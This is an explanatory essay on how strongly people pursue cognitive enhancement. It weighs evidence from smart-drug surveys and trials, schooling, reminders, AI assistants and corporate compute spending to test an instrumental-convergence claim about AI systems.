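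But it does inflate the level of use. In 2017, 22 percent of the American respondents said they had used drugs such as Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), to improve their thinking. Milin and colleagues cite a representative survey of about 102,000 American adults in which only 2.1 percent had misused any prescription stimulant in the past year. That figure should have been the higher of the two, because it also included people who took stimulants for other reasons, such as losing weight.

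Larissa Maier, the psychologist who led the Global Drug Survey analysis, acknowledged that its respondents are unusually interested in drugs. She argued that the findings were still robust because studies of the general population had found similar rates. The American figures are hard to reconcile with that claim.

A self-selected sample can also create a trend where there isn't one. Suppose that 30 percent of keen drug users and 2 percent of everyone else take stimulants to think better, and that neither group ever changes its habits. If keen users make up 10 percent of the respondents one year, the overall rate is

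0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 2% = 4.8%

If they make up 43 percent of the respondents two years later, it is

0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 2% = 14.0%

A change in who answers a survey could nearly triple the rate without anyone changing their behaviour. Only a big change would explain the whole reported rise, and some of the rise may well be real. But the number of respondents fell from 79,640 to 29,758, and different people answered each time. The questions also changed, since the 2017 survey covered sedatives as well as stimulants.

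Researchers can correct for extra drug users in a sample if they know how many extra they have included. Monitoring the Future (2026), a long-running American study, starts with students in randomly selected high schools and follows some of them into adulthood. Where numbers allow, the researchers pick students who already use drugs at three times the normal rate and give each of them correspondingly less weight in the results. The Global Drug Survey has no such correction, because nobody knows how likely a person was to see the link and click on it.

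### Falling use in the United States

Surveys with random samples show nonmedical use of prescription stimulants falling in the United States. In the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of 18- to 25-year-olds who had misused these drugs in the past year fell from 7.5 percent in 2016 to 3.1 percent in 2023, according to *Rapid Evidence Product*, a summary from the American ADHD organisation CHADD. The University of Michigan's *Nonmedical use of prescription ADHD drugs among teens has dropped* reports that teenagers' use also fell between 2005 and 2023.

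About 1.9 percent of American adults misused ADHD medication in 2023, according to a press release about a review of 64 studies (Abrams, 2026, *ADHD medication misuse declines among U.S. adults, study finds*). About 35 percent of these users wanted to concentrate and 31 percent wanted to stay alert or awake, but 16 percent wanted to get high or to counter the effects of other drugs, so not all of the misuse was an attempt to think better.

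Abrams links part of the decline to a shortage of ADHD medicines that began in 2022. At the shortage's peak, about 72 percent of patients had trouble filling their prescriptions. Most people who misuse the drugs get them from friends or relatives, who would have had fewer pills to spare. If the shortage did reduce misuse, access affects how many people use these drugs, as the price explanation predicts. But the shortage can't explain any decline before 2022.

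### Students

Students face frequent tests of their thinking, so researchers have studied them more than any other group. For *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest* (2014), Singh, Bard and Jackson surveyed 877 students in the United Kingdom and Ireland in 2012. They recruited students through social media and university mailing lists, so this sample was also self-selected. They asked about Adderall, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps people awake.

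Only 9.4 percent had ever used one of the three drugs to improve their thinking, and many of those had stopped or had tried it only a few times. About another 20 percent had considered using one. Two-thirds had never heard of the drugs or had no interest in them.

The last group combines students who had never heard of the drug with students who knew of it but had never been interested, and only the second kind had made a choice. For modafinil, almost 59 percent had never heard of it and 24 percent were uninterested. For methylphenidate, which was better known, 18 percent had never heard of it and 58 percent were uninterested, so greater awareness of a drug evidently doesn't guarantee that people will want it.

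*Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university* (Escano, Sezer and Pustjens, 2025) is more recent and found a similar level of use. It surveyed 288 students recruited with flyers around Wageningen, and 33 of them, or 11.5 percent, had ever used what the survey called cognitive-enhancing supplements. The definition covered anything from vitamins to prescription stimulants, and caffeine was the most common answer among users without a prescription. Far more than 33 of the students must drink coffee, so most coffee drinkers presumably didn't think of it as a supplement.

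Other student surveys show how easily the numbers can mislead:

- In *What Drives the Non-Medical Use of Stimulants Among College Students?*, 22 percent of 598 Israeli students reported using stimulants, but 78 percent of those users had an ADHD diagnosis. Users without one made up only about 5 percent of the sample.
- In *Predictors of Psychoactive and Nootropic Substance Use Among Romanian University Healthcare Students*, 362 of 402 students used some kind of enhancer. Rates in this field depend heavily on whether researchers count coffee and dietary supplements.

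Students greatly overestimate how many of their peers take stimulants to study. In a 2021 survey at the University of Antwerp, 6.8 percent of students had ever taken stimulant medication to study better, but on average they guessed that 36.7 percent had (Derickx, van Roozendaal and colleagues, 2025, *Outcome and process evaluation of a social norms approach intervention*). The researchers then ran a social media campaign with the true figures. Antwerp students lowered their guesses by about 4 percentage points compared with students at Ghent University, who weren't targeted. The campaign had no detectable effect on how many students took the drugs.

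This is a reason to be wary of personal impressions, such as that everyone in a competitive profession is taking something, because a few conspicuous users can make a habit look normal.

### Embryos and implants

Drugs wear off within hours or days, but some other methods, such as choosing between embryos, could change the brain for life. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and a company can read the DNA of each and combine many small genetic influences into a score for a trait. In 2025, the American company Nucleus Genomics advertised a $5,999 embryo analysis that included intelligence, while its competitor Herasight charged up to $50,000. Parents must also pay for IVF.

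For *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked more than 6,800 Americans about three ways to improve a future child's chances of getting into a highly ranked college. Sixty-eight percent said they were more likely than not to use a test preparation course, compared with 38 percent for embryo screening and 28 percent for gene editing. The purpose was the same in each case, so the differences must come from how people felt about the methods, and a parent who refuses gene editing may still want a child to do well at school.

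Embryo screening enhances a child rather than the person who pays for it, so it is only indirect evidence that people want to think better themselves. Attitudes to brain implants are more direct evidence. The Pew Research Center (2022), in *AI and Human Enhancement*, asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Twenty percent said they would want one, and 78 percent said they wouldn't. More than half thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good.

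Healthy people couldn't buy such a chip when Pew asked, so these answers are about a hypothetical product. The answers may change if people see colleagues using one safely. For now, most Americans reject the idea even when told the improvement would be large.

### Coffee and the weak drive

Armstrong and colleagues argued that many humans lack the drive to improve themselves that Omohundro expected of AI systems. The figures on drugs and implants support part of this. Few people take prescription or illegal drugs to think better, and many say they wouldn't, even when the question is hypothetical. If people strongly wanted to think better by any available means, we would expect more of them to accept some risk and inconvenience.

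Caffeine use is the main evidence against a general lack of interest in thinking better. Well over half of German adults use caffeine at least partly for this purpose. It is cheap, legal and familiar, acts within the hour, and wears off by itself. We would expect such wide use if people want to think better, but only when the means are cheap, convenient and low-risk.

People also drink coffee because they enjoy it and because regular drinkers feel worse without it. Caffeine tablets contain the same drug without the taste or ritual, and only 2.5 percent of German adults took them to think better. Coffee drinkers have little need for tablets, but the difference in use suggests that far fewer people would take caffeine if it only helped them think more clearly.

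Much caffeine use is also an attempt to get back to normal. Among the students Singh and colleagues surveyed, 61 percent of those who had used caffeine pills took them to make up for lost sleep and 49 percent to enhance their thinking, and they could choose both reasons. A tired driver who stops for an espresso may only want to be as alert as usual.

Caffeine use also doesn't show how much cognitive enhancement people would want if they could keep getting more of it. After a few cups, more coffee makes most people jittery and disrupts their sleep, so they have a good reason to stop even if they would like to think better.

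## How much do people invest in schooling, tools and institutions that extend thinking?

Schooling is a stronger test than coffee of how much people want cognitive enhancement. Drinking coffee takes little effort, while schooling takes more than a decade, and older students give up wages to stay in it. If people had little interest in thinking better, we might expect them to leave school once they could read and do basic arithmetic.

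### The cost of schooling

Most people stay in school much longer than that. At 2022 enrolment rates, a child starting school could expect about 13 years of education, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2023/2024*. Adults aged 25 and over averaged about 9 years, so today's children will probably spend longer in school than their parents did.

Spending on education ranges from 3 to more than 8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total annual output) in the countries compared by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Excluding universities, it was 3.5 percent in the United States, 4.2 percent in South Korea and 2.1 percent in Turkey in 2022, according to *Expenditure on educational institutions as a percentage of GDP*, a table from Germany's research ministry (BMFTR). These shares are an imperfect measure of effort.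 The OECD points out that Luxembourg spends a lot on each student, but its share looks modest because its GDP is so high.

Families often add their own money. A South Korean government survey found that 80 percent of schoolchildren had private tutoring or other paid lessons in 2024. Their families spent 29.2 trillion won, a little over 1 percent of GDP, although this includes some music and sports lessons.

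Much of the world's schooling isn't the student's own choice, however. Nearly three-quarters of education spending in OECD countries goes to primary and secondary schools, where attendance is mostly compulsory and governments pay most of the cost. Adults vote for compulsory schooling and pay taxes to fund it, so it is evidence of demand, but mostly of demand for children to think better. Like embryo screening, it is weaker evidence about whether adults want to improve their own minds.

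### Does school make people more intelligent?

People who spend longer in school score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because clever children stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that used three methods to separate the two explanations:

- Some studies compared people who had the same test score as children but went on to get different amounts of schooling. An extra year went with a gain of about 1 IQ point.
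- Others used changes in the law. When a government raises the school-leaving age, many teenagers stay longer who would otherwise have left, whatever their ability. These studies found about 2 points per year.
- A third group used birthdays. Two children born a week apart, on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling. Here the gain was about 5 points.

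Ritchie and Tucker-Drob analyzed 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and all three methods showed IQ gains from schooling. IQ scores average 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, so even 1 point per year of schooling is worth having if it lasts. The gains seemed to persist into old age in the studies that tested older people.

Each method has a weakness. Two children with equal scores at 11 may still differ in ambition, and the more ambitious one may both stay in school longer and keep improving. The birthday studies tested children while they were still at school, so the gain they found may later fade. The studies also measured the effect of one more year for people who already had several, so we can't multiply the gain by total years of schooling. At 5 points a year, sixteen years would give an absurd 80 points.

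Still, no drug in the student surveys has comparable evidence of a lasting benefit. People spend the most on the method that works best, as we would expect if they wanted to think better and had some idea how.

### What students are paying for

People may invest in schooling for reasons other than learning to think better. An employer who can't observe how able an applicant is may use a degree as a sign of ability and persistence, which would give students a reason to get the degree even if they learned nothing. Economists call this signalling. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that it accounts for about 80 percent of the financial return to education. One piece of evidence is that the year in which students graduate raises their earnings much more than the years before it, though they are unlikely to learn much more in that year.

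Caplan's figure is at the high end, and the Ritchie and Tucker-Drob results are hard to reconcile with a school system that teaches almost nothing. But even if he is right, a fifth of an education budget of 5 percent of GDP is still 1 percent of GDP. The calculation is rough, because signalling explains why employers pay graduates more, but students may enrol for other reasons, such as a love of history.

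Free online courses come closer to separating learning from credentials. Harvard and MIT have put hundreds of courses online since 2012, and anyone could take them for free or pay for a certificate. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC pivot*, found that about 3 percent of all participants finished their course in 2017–18, compared with 46 percent of those who had signed up for a certificate.

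People who pay are already more committed, so the certificate can't explain the whole difference. Some of those who didn't pay probably got what they needed from two lectures and left. But the result is consistent with many people being curious enough to enrol in a free statistics course, and few being willing to put in the considerable time and effort to work through all twelve weeks for the knowledge alone.

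Competition adds another motive. If the best universities have 1,000 places, tutoring can help one child get in, but tutoring every child doesn't add more places. A family in Seoul may therefore pay for lessons just to keep its child from falling behind. The family wants its child to think better than others, and might spend much less if other families stopped paying for lessons. This is still instrumental demand for cognitive enhancement, and it could be very strong, but its strength depends on having rivals.

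### Notes, reminders and other tools

External tools usually take much less effort than a course. Psychologists call one common use of them cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, to reduce mental demands. Examples include writing a shopping list and tilting your head to read a crooked sign instead of rotating the letters in your mind.

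Risko and Gilbert argue that people decide whether to offload a mental task partly by judging how well they would do without help. Those judgements are often wrong. People who overrate their memory may shop without a list and forget the milk, and people who underrate it may write down things they would have remembered.

Sam Gilbert and colleagues put a price on offloading in *Optimal use of reminders* (2020). Participants had to drag numbered circles off a screen in order and remember to treat a few of them differently. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each special circle they got right, or set reminders and earn fewer. Suppose someone remembers 60 percent of the circles unaided and nearly all of them with reminders. Memory earns an average of

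0.60 × 10 = 6 points

per circle, so reminders are worth using whenever they pay more than 6 points, and not when they pay less.

The participants used reminders less when doing so meant giving up more points, but on average they still used them too much, losing points to avoid relying on memory. Underconfidence explained part of this bias. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020, *Excessive use of reminders*) found that it shrank when participants' pay depended on their points, which suggests that some of them had been using reminders to save effort.

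Offloading mental work onto tools is ambiguous evidence for a drive to think better. A person who uses a shopping list makes fewer mistakes but also thinks less. A drive to achieve more and a preference for less mental work would both lead to heavy use of tools, so we can only tell them apart by looking at what people do with the time and attention they save.

### AI assistants

AI assistants can take over much more than a list can, such as summarising a contract or finding a mistake in a budget. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well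 for 0.04 cents a question.

Use of AI has risen as its price has fallen. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 American employees and found that the share who used AI frequently rose from under 10 percent in 2023 to over 27 percent in early 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a random sample, found that by August 2026, 32 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily.

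Business use of AI has also grown. The Census Bureau asked American firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent because the new wording counted, for example, a plumber who used AI only to draft emails. Under the new wording, the share has continued to grow, from 17–20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*) to about a quarter by December (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

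Other counts are much higher. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure from 18 to 32 percent in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals instead of firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending data from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and whose customers aren't a random sample of firms.

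| What was counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, around the end of 2025 (Bonney and colleagues) | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees (Bonney and colleagues) | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 (Allen) | 41% |
| US firms paying for an AI product, September 2026 (St. Louis Fed) | over 50% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |

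Someone could cite the bottom row as evidence that people are eager for better thinking, or the top row to cast doubt on it. The high figure calls for caution because, although more than two-thirds of the executives surveyed used AI regularly, average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Falling prices may not have caused the growth, because the assistants also became more capable and more familiar over the same years. The size of the fall also depends on how we measure it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared more than 21,000 posted prices and found that they fell by about half each year after adjusting for quality, which is fast but far less than 13-fold. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the extra text offset the lower prices.

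For an individual, though, money has hardly been an obstacle to using AI since OpenAI released a free version of ChatGPT in late 2022. In July 2025, 60 percent of American adults said they had used AI to search for information, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025). That is very fast for a new technology, but the other 40 percent had never tried this simple use of a free tool. Almost half of the employees in Gallup's August 2026 figures used AI at work less than a few times a year or not at all.

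Some of them have jobs, such as bricklaying, in which a chatbot is little help. Others would have to learn what it is good at and check its answers, which takes time even when the tool is free. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively supported AI use were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. The managers may have made AI easier to use, or they may have been most supportive where it was most useful. Either way, an explanation based on price also has to account for time, effort and permission.

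### Does a tool add to thinking or replace it?

Frequent AI users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). They may have spent the saved time on other demanding work. But people are poor judges of their own effort, so experiments are more informative.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but many had apparently just asked for the answers. On an exam without the chatbot, the chatbot group did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it.

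Another group used a chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers and didn't reveal the answers. These students did 127 percent better than the control group in practice, but about as well in the exam.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers complete programming tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

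*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. Each of the 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and one in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The study covered only two lessons, and a tutor might lose some of its appeal over a whole term.

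So the same technology can leave a person more or less able to think alone, depending on how they use it. In the cost-benefit test, the loss of unaided skill belongs in *r*, the expected loss from side effects. The loss is small for a surveyor who can't do long division, because a calculator is always at hand. It is large if the tool may become unavailable, or if the user needs the skill to notice when the tool is wrong. For example, a developer who can't read the code an assistant wrote will struggle to fix it when it fails.

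Under the broad definition of cognitive enhancement, the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot were enhanced while they had it, because student and chatbot together solved more problems. But they were no more interested in mathematics than before, and possibly had less reason to think about it. High demand for assistants that do the work may mainly be evidence that people want the results of thinking.

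This weakens the evidence for a human drive to become smarter more than it weakens the case for instrumental convergence. An agent that wants compute for instrumental reasons also wants the results, and it needn't enjoy thinking, just as a shopper can write a list without enjoying it.

### Firms, laboratories and markets

People relied on other people's thinking long before they could rely on machines. Someone with a strange rash can benefit from a doctor's six years at medical school in a 15-minute appointment, and so can thousands of other patients. Bostrom noted that expert advice reduces the value of learning things oneself. People may make little effort to improve their own brains partly because they rely so heavily on other people's.

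A firm organises this division of thought. In a repair shop, the person at the desk handles ordinary problems and passes difficult ones to a specialist, so that the specialist's time isn't wasted on flat tyres. The firm also stores what its members learn in manuals, databases and habits, so a new mechanic can benefit from a mistake made twenty years ago, even if the person who made it has forgotten it.

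Laboratories bring together people who could not master each other's subjects in a lifetime. In 2015, two teams at the CERN particle physics laboratory near Geneva published a joint paper with 5,154 authors that measured the mass of the Higgs boson. Nobody could have done all of that work alone, even in several lifetimes.

Markets can combine knowledge that no single person has in full. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a tin mine closes, the price rises, and manufacturers around the world start to use less tin. They don't need to know about the mine, only how the price of tin compares with the cost of a substitute.

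Pooling judgements can also make them more accurate. Suppose each of three inspectors is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78 percent. With eleven such inspectors it would be about 92 percent. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, for instance because they trained on the same faulty manual.

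The need to coordinate limits how much a group gains by adding people. In a group of *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, which makes 10 pairs in a group of 5 and 1,225 in a group of 50. The computer scientist Fred Brooks used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The new programmers also need training, which takes time from those already on the project. Managers can reduce the number of conversations by dividing a project into separate parts, but someone then has to make the parts fit together. Copies of a program might need less effort to coordinate, but they would probably still need some.

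Buying expertise from outside has costs too. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using the market is expensive. A restaurant that hired a cook by auction every evening, for example, would have to spend time comparing bids. The best size for a firm depends on whether managing one more employee costs more than negotiating one more contract.

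Most people take a job for the salary, and pooling their thinking with others is a by-product. Owners come closer to seeking that pooled thinking, because they pay for engineers and research departments in the expectation of making better products. Spending on institutions is therefore better evidence about what organisations seek than about what motivates their members.

### Organisations as a rival reference class

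Organisations have goals, make plans and can buy more thinking. If we use them instead of individuals to predict what AI systems will do, demand looks much stronger, at least for compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The doubling time in the title follows from the growth rate:

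12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

At that pace, the amount sold each quarter would rise almost 16-fold in three years. It grew even faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

No comparable growth appears in the human record. A person's years of schooling don't double every nine months, and a person can attend only one lecture at a time, whereas a company with enough money and electricity can install fifty times as many processors.

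Firms resemble AI agents in other ways that matter for the cost-benefit test. A firm has no fixed lifespan, so *n*, the number of future decisions that better thinking would improve, can be very large. It can try new software in one department and remove it if it fails, which keeps *r* low. Its aims are usually simpler than a person's. It may also lose customers to a competitor if it doesn't adopt a useful tool, a threat that a parent who skips an evening class doesn't face.

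The companies that buy the most AI chips are an unusual sample because most of them sell computing or AI services. They buy processors much as a bakery buys flour, to supply their customers. Rapid growth in their orders may show that customers want more AI, but it doesn't necessarily show that the companies want more computing power for their own thinking. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce it. Much of the growth in chip sales therefore reflects what customers want, or what investors think they will want. Some of those customers use AI to extend their own thinking, while others use it for entertainment.

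Compute that a company uses for its own work would be better evidence. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared. The company is paying for machine thinking to do work its engineers would otherwise do, which is close to what Omohundro expected of a self-improving program. But an AI company has unusually good access to AI and unusually strong reasons to believe in it, and its people decide how much to spend.

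Judging demand from such companies alone would repeat the mistake of estimating drug use from people who answer a drug survey. Ordinary firms are much less eager. In the latest Census figures, about three-quarters of American businesses had not recently used AI. Large firms use it most, but only 40.7 percent of those with at least 250 employees had recently used it as of October 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

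Those executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. For a firm that produces $10 million worth of goods a year, that would be about $140,000 in extra output with the same staff. That gain would justify spending $20,000 a year on AI but not $200,000, so the firm would buy some compute and stop when more would cost more than it earned.

The biggest buyers have limits too, though much higher ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they can keep buying at the same rate only by drawing on savings or raising money from investors and lenders, who can refuse.

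## Why do people not seek more enhancement?

People who skip an evening class may be weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, as firms do when they buy computing power, or they may not care much about thinking better. An observer can't tell which from their absence alone.

The price explanation predicts that most people will take up an enhancement once it is cheap, safe and effective, whereas the motive explanation predicts that most will still decline it, even if it is free. Similarly, a free ticket will draw someone who avoids the opera because tickets cost $200, but not someone who dislikes opera. To use this test, we need to know how good the available enhancements are.

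### What smart drugs do

In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three popular "smart drugs" on 40 healthy adults solving knapsack problems. The aim in a knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit.

Suppose a bag can hold 10 kg, and the items are a $66 lamp that weighs 6 kg and two $50 radios that weigh 5 kg each. The best choice is the two radios, which are worth $100 together. The obvious method, starting with the item that has the most value per kilogram, selects the lamp and leaves no room for either radio. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible combinations, so it helps to search systematically. Planning a delivery round is hard in a similar way, and Bowman and colleagues thought such problems were closer to everyday work than the simple memory and reaction tests in earlier drug studies.

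The volunteers, aged 18 to 35, came in four times, at least a week apart. Each time they took an identical-looking capsule of methylphenidate (30 mg), dextroamphetamine (15 mg), modafinil (200 mg) or a placebo. Everyone took all four, in different orders, and the trial was double-blind. Ninety minutes after taking each capsule, the volunteers attempted eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

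Participants put in more effort when they took the drugs. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds to an attempt, an increase of around 50 percent according to Good Morning America, and dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds. On either drug, participants also moved items in or out of the bag six or seven more times. The increases on modafinil were smaller and may have been due to chance.

The extra work didn't lead to better solutions. Volunteers found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between the drugs and the placebo. The bags they packed on the drugs were worth slightly less on average, and each move added less value. The first full bag they tried also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that their searches became less systematic.

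The drugs affected people differently. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and people who gained less tended to rise above it. Luck could explain part of this, since someone who was lucky on the placebo day would probably do worse on another day. But luck alone would bring the best performers back towards the average, not below it.

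All the volunteers took single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, and none had used such drugs before. A regular user who takes a smaller dose to finish an essay might benefit more. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that people who work longer are thinking better.

The drugs do somewhat better on simpler tests. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of people who weren't short of sleep. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 is small, and would put an average person ahead of about 58 percent of people instead of 50 percent.

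| Drug | Studies | Average effect | Abilities that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), self-control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating what one holds in mind (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21, not statistically significant | None |

Roberts and colleagues concluded that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve thinking, but their data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a moderate benefit. The drug's average effect was as large as methylphenidate's, though it varied much more between studies.

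The true averages may well be smaller than those in the table, because another 22 papers, many of which found no effect, didn't report usable figures. Other reviews came to similar conclusions. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* found an effect of 0.10 across 19 trials. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* combined 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, found signs that unfavorable results had gone unpublished, and described the overall effect as "probably modest".

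It also suggests that healthy people may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for better thinking. This would fit the knapsack trial, in which the drugs made people persist. It would also explain why people keep taking the drugs even though a double-blind trial described in *Enhancement stimulants* found that Adderall had no effect on many mental abilities. A student who takes Adderall before revising may do so mainly to make revision less boring.

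In the cost-benefit test, these drugs have a small *g* (the average gain per decision), which may be negative for some people. They also carry risks. Amphetamine and methylphenidate are controlled drugs because people can become dependent on them, and *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes concerns about their long-term effects on mental and physical health. There are also better uses for the same money. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, exercise and computer training, and concluded that the drugs were no more effective. Someone who badly wanted to think better could therefore reasonably choose more sleep over smart drugs.

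### Why the brain is hard to improve

Better chemistry may one day produce better drugs, but evolution gives us a reason to expect easy improvements to the brain to be rare. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg recommend asking why any proposed enhancement hasn't already evolved. If a little more of some brain chemical made people better at everything, ancestors who produced more of it would probably have left more descendants, and by now nearly everyone would produce that much.

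Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer:

- Conditions have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce. It would be a minor problem for someone with a full fridge.
- People want things that natural selection doesn't favour. Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and a gift for chess may not be one of them.
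- Evolution couldn't produce the improvement. It proceeds by small changes to what already exists, and no series of small mutations leads to a brain with a built-in calculator.

If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (Hills and Hertwig, 2011) similarly argues that most mental gains should come with trade-offs, because more of a good trait often helps only up to a point and can weaken something else. Jill Price, who remembers almost every day of her life since her teens, has described her memory as a burden.

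The knapsack results look like a trade-off of this kind. Roberts and colleagues mention a theory that the brain chemicals these drugs boost, such as dopamine, improve thinking up to an ideal level and then make it worse. If so, a pill would help people below that level and harm those already at it. Bowman and colleagues didn't measure dopamine, so the theory is only one possible reason the best performers lost the most.

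The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect drugs to have drawbacks, but doesn't prove that every drug will. It hardly applies to tools. Natural selection could not have produced a notebook or a search engine, so the fact that it didn't is no sign that these tools have hidden drawbacks. This would help explain why people put far more effort into schools and tools than into altering their brains.

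### The effort of thinking

Schooling works better than pills, but it takes a lot of hard thinking, which people tend to avoid. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 43 people each chose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a number, and people had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The colour usually stayed the same from one card to the next in one deck but usually changed in the other, so people choosing the second deck had to keep switching between the two tasks.

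Thirty-six of the 43 participants chose the easier deck more often. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they weren't trying to leave early. They also weren't only avoiding mistakes, since even people who made more mistakes with the easier deck tended to prefer it. Most of the 12 people who said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks preferred the easier one too.

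*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* repeated the card test with 811 people, who chose the easier option 65 percent of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, so difficulty with thinking doesn't fully explain the preference for easy tasks.

Small payments can overcome this reluctance. In another experiment by Kool and colleagues, people won a game by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. Partway through many games, the board changed, sometimes making the opposite goal quicker to reach, but switching goals took mental effort. Unpaid players stuck with the slower goal in 43 percent of these cases, although they picked the slower goal only 34 percent of the time when starting a new game. Players who earned 1 or 10 cents per game stuck with the slower goal 32 percent of the time and picked it 30 percent of the time in a new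 game, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the larger payment worked no better than the smaller one.

People can give up much more money to avoid mental effort when the task is harder. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used a test in which participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches an earlier one. The easy version compares each letter with the previous one, and a hard version compares it with the letter four places back. Participants could earn $2 for repeating the hard version or a smaller sum for the easy one, and the researchers adjusted the smaller sum until participants found the two offers equally attractive.

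For young adults this happened at $0.98, so they were willing to give up $1.02 to avoid the hard version. Older adults, with an average age of 75, would give up $1.60. A round of 64 letters took about four or five minutes, so the young adults were giving up roughly $12 to $15 an hour. Fear of failing doesn't fully explain this, because pay depended on trying, not on the score, and harder versions remained less attractive after the researchers took performance into account.

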